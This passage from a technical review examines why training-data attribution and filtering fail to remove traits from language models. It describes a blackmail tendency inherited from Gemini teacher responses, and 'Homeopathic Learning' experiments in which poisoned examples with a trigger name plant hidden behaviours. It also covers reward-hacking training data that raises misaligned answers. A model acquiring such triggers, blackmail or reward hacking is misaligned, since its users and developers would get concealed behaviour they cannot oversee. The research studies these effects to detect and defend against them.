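The same happened with blackmail and the 540 prompts on which either teacher played a role. Dropping these prompts does not remove the trait, because the remaining Gemini responses are enough to produce it when nothing contradicts them. OLMo's responses to the same prompts do contradict them, by giving the student direct examples of different behaviour. Anyone who looked only at the first two rows would call these prompts the source of the trait and wrongly forecast that dropping them would remove it.

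Blackmail was especially easy to transfer. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, was enough to increase blackmail. By contrast, when Engels and Nanda mixed the two teachers' responses at random, doubts about the date grew smoothly with the share of Gemini responses.

They argue that ordinary attribution suits traits that depend on a few examples, because it simulates removing a small amount of data. When any sufficiently large part of the data can produce the trait, removing a few examples doesn't change the trait. Swapping the responses also lets a researcher change a large part of the data without changing the prompts or shrinking the training set.

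### Why filtering fails

Elicitation is the most convincing explanation for most of the OLMo habits. The mid-trained model showed many of them as soon as it answered like an assistant, and filtering worked a little better on a model that had skipped mid-training. But elicitation can't explain everything, since the validation of feelings seemed to be taught and still resisted filtering. The simplest form of the explanation also fails for Gemini, because changing the teacher would not have removed the doubts about the date and the blackmail if pretraining had determined them.

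The main alternative is that fine-tuning teaches these habits through weak signals in a large share of the responses. The Gemini results support this, because dropping the obvious prompts left the trait in place, while changing the teacher for all prompts largely removed it. These signals don't have to be the kind that pass only between models with the same initial parameters, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different ones. They may be in single words. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that when a model picks up a preference from unrelated text, filtering individual tokens worked much better than filtering whole examples. EK-FAC did slightly worse at this than a simpler baseline.

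The two explanations can be combined. In the comments on the OLMo study, a researcher who had worked on Phantom Transfer proposed that small features throughout the text make one assistant character more likely than others, and that this character comes with its own preferences. The authors found this reasonable for SFT. For Phantom Transfer, they leaned towards subtle meaning as the explanation, because they suspected that a real expert on Catholicism could see that each pro-Catholic response slightly favours it.

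Rosser and Lee recognise that their coding experiment can't separate elicitation from weak signals, because the coding responses might carry traces of their teacher's politics. Repeating the experiment with different teachers would help distinguish the two. If a model fine-tuned on code leans liberal whoever wrote the solutions, the lean was probably there already, but if the lean changes to match the teacher's, the solutions must carry it. In their replies, Rosser and Lee expressed interest in such experiments.

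Poor attribution explains part of the failure, mostly for EK-FAC. EK-FAC hardly beat random choice in the control, and its rankings didn't predict the effects of deletion in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Poor attribution explains less of the failure for the probe and the judge, which found the planted finance data and the refusal examples but made little difference to the other habits. Better rankings alone would probably not have removed those habits.

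A developer can learn much of this before calculating any scores by fine-tuning once on an unrelated part of the data. If the habit appears at full strength after training on code alone, deleting a small set of other documents is unlikely to remove it. In the OLMo study, this check would have correctly ruled out the liberal lean and the both-sides framing as targets for filtering and identified refusal as the best one. It would have been less reliable for the validation of feelings, which was weaker after training on code but persisted after the deletions.

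## When the effects of training examples do not add up

Deleting a tenth of the fine-tuning data left most of the OLMo model's behaviors in place, as one would expect if many documents could each sustain the same behavior on their own. Nearly all estimators score each training example separately and add the scores to forecast the effect of removing a group, so even perfect scores for individual examples might not have forecast this result.

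Adding up scores is convenient because, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes, it requires only one set of scores per test query for groups of every size. The group of a given size predicted to be most influential consists of the examples with the highest scores. But the sum ignores interactions between examples, and it can count the same contribution several times when the data contain near-duplicates.

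### Two copies of the same example

Suppose θ is one parameter of a larger model, and only two training examples affect it. The examples are identical, each with loss (θ − 1)², and training adds a small penalty, 0.1θ². With *k* copies of the example in the training set, training minimises *k*(θ − 1)² + 0.1θ², which gives θ = *k*/(*k* + 0.1). The measured quantity is θ.

| Copies left | True θ | Forecast from influence functions | Forecast from exact single removals |
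|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.930 | 0.909 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.907 | 0.866 |

The scores in the last column have no estimation error, because they come from retraining without one copy. Each score is 0.043, so their sum predicts a fall of 0.087 from removing both copies, but the true fall is 0.952. Either copy can keep θ near 1 without the other, so both look unimportant when removed one at a time.

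A datamodel fitted to random halves of the data would give each copy a coefficient of 0.476. Together, these coefficients correctly predict the effect of removing both copies, but 0.476 is eleven times too large for removing only one, and no single score per copy can be right for both changes.

The opposite error occurs when examples have an effect only in combination. If a model learns a fact only when two documents are both present, removing either one eliminates the whole effect. Adding the effects of the two separate removals then gives twice the true effect of removing both.

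*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) calls the two errors amplification, when a group's effect exceeds the sum of its members' individual effects, and cancellation, when it falls short. Both can mislead someone who picks the top-ranked examples. In one of the paper's regression examples, the most influential pair is two points with unusual inputs that lie close together, so each partly hides the other's effect. Two other points have the largest individual effects.

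*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) explains that effects do not add up because the exact change in a regression coefficient when a group is deleted is a ratio of two sums over that group. The ratio is not additive, even though each sum is. The effect of deletions on a mean is a ratio of the same kind.

### Group forecasts in linear classifiers

These examples are extreme, and sums of scores have worked better on real data. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested such sums in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regression on five datasets, including spam, hospital records and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the forecasts fail, mostly by grouping examples that shared a feature, a class or a strong influence on the same test example.

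The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The forecasts usually understated the size of the effect, often by a lot. The main exception was groups whose removal lowered the test loss. Groups that arise naturally gave similar results. When Koh and colleagues removed each crowdworker's sentence pairs in turn, the rank correlation was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

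They explain the understatement with a more accurate forecast, the Newton approximation, which recomputes the curvature without the removed group. For copies of a single example, the result is simple:

corrected forecast = sum of scores / (1 − *x*),

where *x* is the share of the curvature in the copies' direction that comes from the copies themselves. In the two-copy example, *x* is 2/2.1, or 0.952, so the correction multiplies the forecast by 21. This turns 0.045 into the true 0.952. For a group with *x* = 0.1, the correction is only 11%.

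The formula also implies that if *x* is similar for all groups, the sum keeps them in the right order, because it understates their effects by similar factors. If one group supplies nearly all the examples of its kind, its effect can be far larger than its place in the ranking suggests. Removing every document on a subject is closer to this case than removing a random tenth of the data. Koh and colleagues constructed datasets where the ranking failed, and some where the influence forecast and the Newton forecast had opposite signs. They could not explain why the forecasts worked so much better on real datasets.

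The Newton approximation needs a new matrix inverse for each group. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, avoid this by adding a term for interactions between pairs of examples. For a small group, this amounts to keeping the first two terms of the series

1/(1 − *x*) = 1 + *x* + *x*² + …,

where an ordinary influence function keeps only the first. Two terms are almost enough when *x* is 0.1, giving 1.1 instead of 1.11. When *x* is 0.952, they give 1.95 instead of 21.

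With logistic regression on handwritten digits, the second-order term improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55% when half of the data was removed. It helped even with small groups if their members came from the same class. But the term can't correct a first-order estimate that is already unreliable. On a neural network with two hidden layers, the estimates with and without it both understated the effects, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

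Interactions cause only part of the understatement. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples when a model has about as many parameters as training examples or more, even in logistic regression. The rescaled version takes little extra compute and was significantly more accurate on real datasets. In the two-copy example, rescaling each score separately would give the exact effect of removing one copy, 0.043, but the two scores would still sum to 0.087.

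### Attribution decay in image generators

Large datasets contain many partial substitutes for any one example, so removing a single example should matter less as the dataset grows. Dai and Gifford found this pattern in their image generators, which can drop any one unit of the training data (a picture, a person or an artist) without retraining. They define an image's counterfactual radius as the largest change that dropping any single unit causes in it.

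Each generator averages the outputs of its separately trained components. Each unit of training data is assigned to a different combination of components, and all combinations are the same size. Deleting every component trained on one unit therefore still leaves, for each other unit, at least one component that was trained on it. With twenty components and ten assigned to each unit, there are 184,756 possible combinations, enough to give every image in the largest training set its own.

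Across 24 generators, the average radius shrank as a power of the number of training images, a trend Dai and Gifford call attribution decay. The power law fit differences between pixels better (R² = 0.85) than differences in what the images depict (R² = 0.59). In a generator trained on 1,336 artworks, one output most resembled a painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and omitting Campin's work changed it markedly. In a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, one output most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but omitting all of Jones's work left it largely unchanged. In a test with black-and-white pixel images of digits, 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed identical whichever unit was omitted.

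Dai and Gifford conjecture that the important features are spread redundantly through the training set. If so, removing near-duplicates should make outputs easier to attribute. But the small effects of individual pictures don't prove redundancy, because each picture is also a smaller share of a larger training set.

To rule out that explanation, they split the digits into 96 random units and always removed one. The radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images. This control is weaker than it looks because each unit also grew, from about 3 images to about 85, and the peculiarities of individual images average out in a larger random unit. Even if effects added up, removing one unit from the larger set would change the output between five and six times less than removing one from the smaller set.

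The decay is therefore consistent with redundancy, but ordinary averaging could explain some of it. Either way, near-zero scores for single units do not reliably predict the effect of removing many of them. Dai and Gifford point out that researchers usually test attribution methods by removing large amounts of influential data.

### Homeopathic learning

Data can also have little effect until other data are added. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on "poisoned" examples, which came from a source associated with some trait and shared a trigger, such as a user's name. In the main experiment, they instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its responses contained only numbers. The clean examples were similar lists that the same model wrote for other users without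 the instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned new copies of the model and asked them everyday questions.

| Fine-tuning data | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 30,000 clean examples | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned examples | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned examples, trained for as many steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned examples | at most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples | 72% |

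The model trained on the mixture never answered other users in German. Clarke and colleagues named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that dilution strengthens a remedy.

The same pattern appeared with misalignment. In the poisoned examples, an assistant gamed the success criterion of a small task, under a system prompt that asked only for a solution that passes the grading script. Such an "inoculation prompt" is supposed to tie the bad behaviour to the request, so that the model behaves well when the request is absent. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples.

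After training on poisoned examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%, even though the model had seen a fifth as many poisoned examples. Under the assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. A safety test of the poisoned data alone would have found almost no effect. The increase to 15.7% is modest, however, and each figure averages the highest rates that three runs reached during training.

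The effect depended on the clean data resembling the poisoned data. Replacing that clean data with general instructions lowered the misalignment rate to 9.7%, and replacing it with mathematics problems lowered the rate to 6.0%. In the German experiment, general instructions had no effect.

### A regression that reproduces the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael), so the data don't reveal which of them goes with the trait. Let *t* be the part of the trait that the model links to the task and *g* the part it links to the trigger, with the full trait equal to 1. Leaving out noise, training minimises

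*n*ₚ(1 − *t* − *g*)² + *q*·*n*꜀·*t*² + *a*·*t*² + *c*·*g*².

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms are the penalties. A page of numbers is a much stronger feature than a name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change to the model, and *a* is far smaller than *c*. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

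*g* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q*·*n*꜀)).

Only *g* matters in conversation, where the name may appear but the number task doesn't.

Clarke and colleagues chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With these constants, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *g* = 0.03, because nearly all of the trait is linked to the task. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which shifts the trait's link to the name. Adding 5,000 of them raises *g* to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. Adding unrelated data instead leaves *g* at 0.03.

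Scoring each dataset by itself would therefore miss the danger. Removing all the poisoned examples from a run on poisoned data lowers *g* by only 0.03. In a run on clean data, *g* is zero no matter how many examples there are.

Scores computed on the mixture would also fail in this model:

| Change to the mixture of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples | Fall in *g* forecast from derivatives | True fall |
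|---|---|---|
| Remove all the clean examples | 0.009 | 0.73 |
| Remove all the poisoned examples | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The clean examples can replace one another, so each has a tiny score, even though the trait depends on having enough of them. The true effects of the two groups add up to 1.49, about twice the mixture's *g* of 0.76, because the effect requires both groups. An influence function applied to the poisoned model could correctly forecast the direction of the effect of adding clean data, but for 5,000 clean examples it would predict a rise of about 3.1, when the true rise is 0.59.

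The students' internal activations fit this account. Training only on poisoned lists shifted a student's activations slightly towards German on all prompts, though not enough to change its answers. Training on the mixture shifted them about six times as far when the prompt mentioned Michael and hardly at all otherwise.

The regression doesn't explain every result. Gemma-3-4b learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean ones, which the formula rules out. Risky financial advice did not need clean data to make a model misaligned, and Clarke and colleagues found no homeopathic effect in that experiment. They built the poisoned datasets themselves and used small models, so it's unclear how often the effects of ordinary training examples fail to add up.

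### Influence that changes during training

A single score per example also leaves out how the example's effect changes during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear network to predict the features of objects such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine. Such a network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then one species from another. Early in training, the dog example lowered the loss on the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, the dog example raised the loss on the sparrow.

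Lee and colleagues retrained without the dog, compared the losses throughout training, and found a similar reversal. They also removed examples for only short periods. The effect was largest when the removal coincided with the peak of the estimated influence.

They estimated similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The influence between words that repeat an earlier pattern began to rise about 128 steps into training, peaked at around 30,000 steps and then fell. Training on opening brackets at first helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but later made those predictions worse. These estimates were made without retraining the models, but an experiment on a small language model supports them. Giving repeated patterns extra weight just as the model began learning to continue them sped up that learning more than adding the weight earlier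 did.

Unrolling methods add up an example's effects over training, so effects of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose a document lowers a test loss by 0.30 in the first pass over the data and raises it by 0.25 in the second. Its total score is a reduction of 0.05, so if the two effects add up, the score correctly forecasts that removing the document from both passes would raise the loss by 0.05. But removing it only from the second pass would lower the loss by 0.25.

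An additive forecast can handle this problem by giving each use of an example its own weight in **w**. MAGIC already computes the effect of each step before adding it to the total. Someone who kept those effects separate could forecast the result of changing when the model sees an example, provided that training is smooth enough for the derivatives to be useful.

### Bayesian influence functions

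Lee and colleagues tracked influence with a Bayesian influence function, because the ordinary formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* describes how to compute it. Starting from a checkpoint, a sampler repeatedly takes a gradient step, adds random noise and pulls the parameters back towards the checkpoint. This yields many slightly different models. The score is

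influence = −Cov(loss on the training example, measured quantity),

with the covariance taken over those models. If a training loss and a test loss rise and fall together, extra weight on the training example favours models in which both are low. The method needs no inverse Hessian and works at any checkpoint.

It also suggests why influence can spike when a model moves from one stage to the next. Suppose the sampled models fall into two types, and the losses on the dog and the sparrow are both 2 lower in one type than in the other. The difference between the types adds π(1 − π) × 2 × 2 to the covariance, where π is the first type's share of the models. This term is 1 when the types are equally common and 0.36 when one type makes up 90% of the models.

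On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian scores had the same LDS as EK-FAC's to within the margin of error, but took about five times as long to compute. They did worse than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of sampling. For the largest Pythia models and a few hundred text sequences, computing them was about a hundred times faster than using EK-FAC, but the researchers did not check the results by retraining.

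Bayesian influence functions can correct errors that come from a poor Hessian or an unfinished training run, but not errors that come from assuming the effects of examples add up. Their scores are covariances, which add, so the score for removing two copies of an example is still the sum of the scores for each copy.

### Forecasts that include interactions

Redundancy and dependence on other data require a forecast that takes account of which examples are present together. For two groups of data, A and B, four training runs are enough to measure this:

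interaction = f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither).

In the German experiment, the interaction is 72 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 72 percentage points if the original model also never answers Michael in German. The whole effect then comes from the interaction, so more accurate scores for the separate groups would not reveal it.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly. A thousand groups form 499,500 pairs, and Chang and colleagues' 365 million passages form about 7 × 10¹⁶. Pairs aren't always enough either. If any one of ten copies suffices, the loss contains a term such as

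(1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂) … (1 − *w*₁₀),

which is 1 only when all ten are missing. Multiplied out, it has 1,024 terms, including one that involves all ten copies at once. Written as a product, it has only ten factors. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* takes advantage of this. It proves that redundant and complementary groups can create interactions among many groups that still have a compact factored form, and it fits that form directly.

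Even a compact formula has to be fitted to informative training runs. Random halves of the data almost never leave out all ten copies, so whoever fits the model has to guess which groups matter and deliberately remove each one whole. The results from Clarke and colleagues suggest looking for data that share a task and format but differ in some marker, such as a name, a system prompt or a source tag. Removing the marker may be easier than forecasting its effect. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the examples in nine versions of their German experiment, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine.
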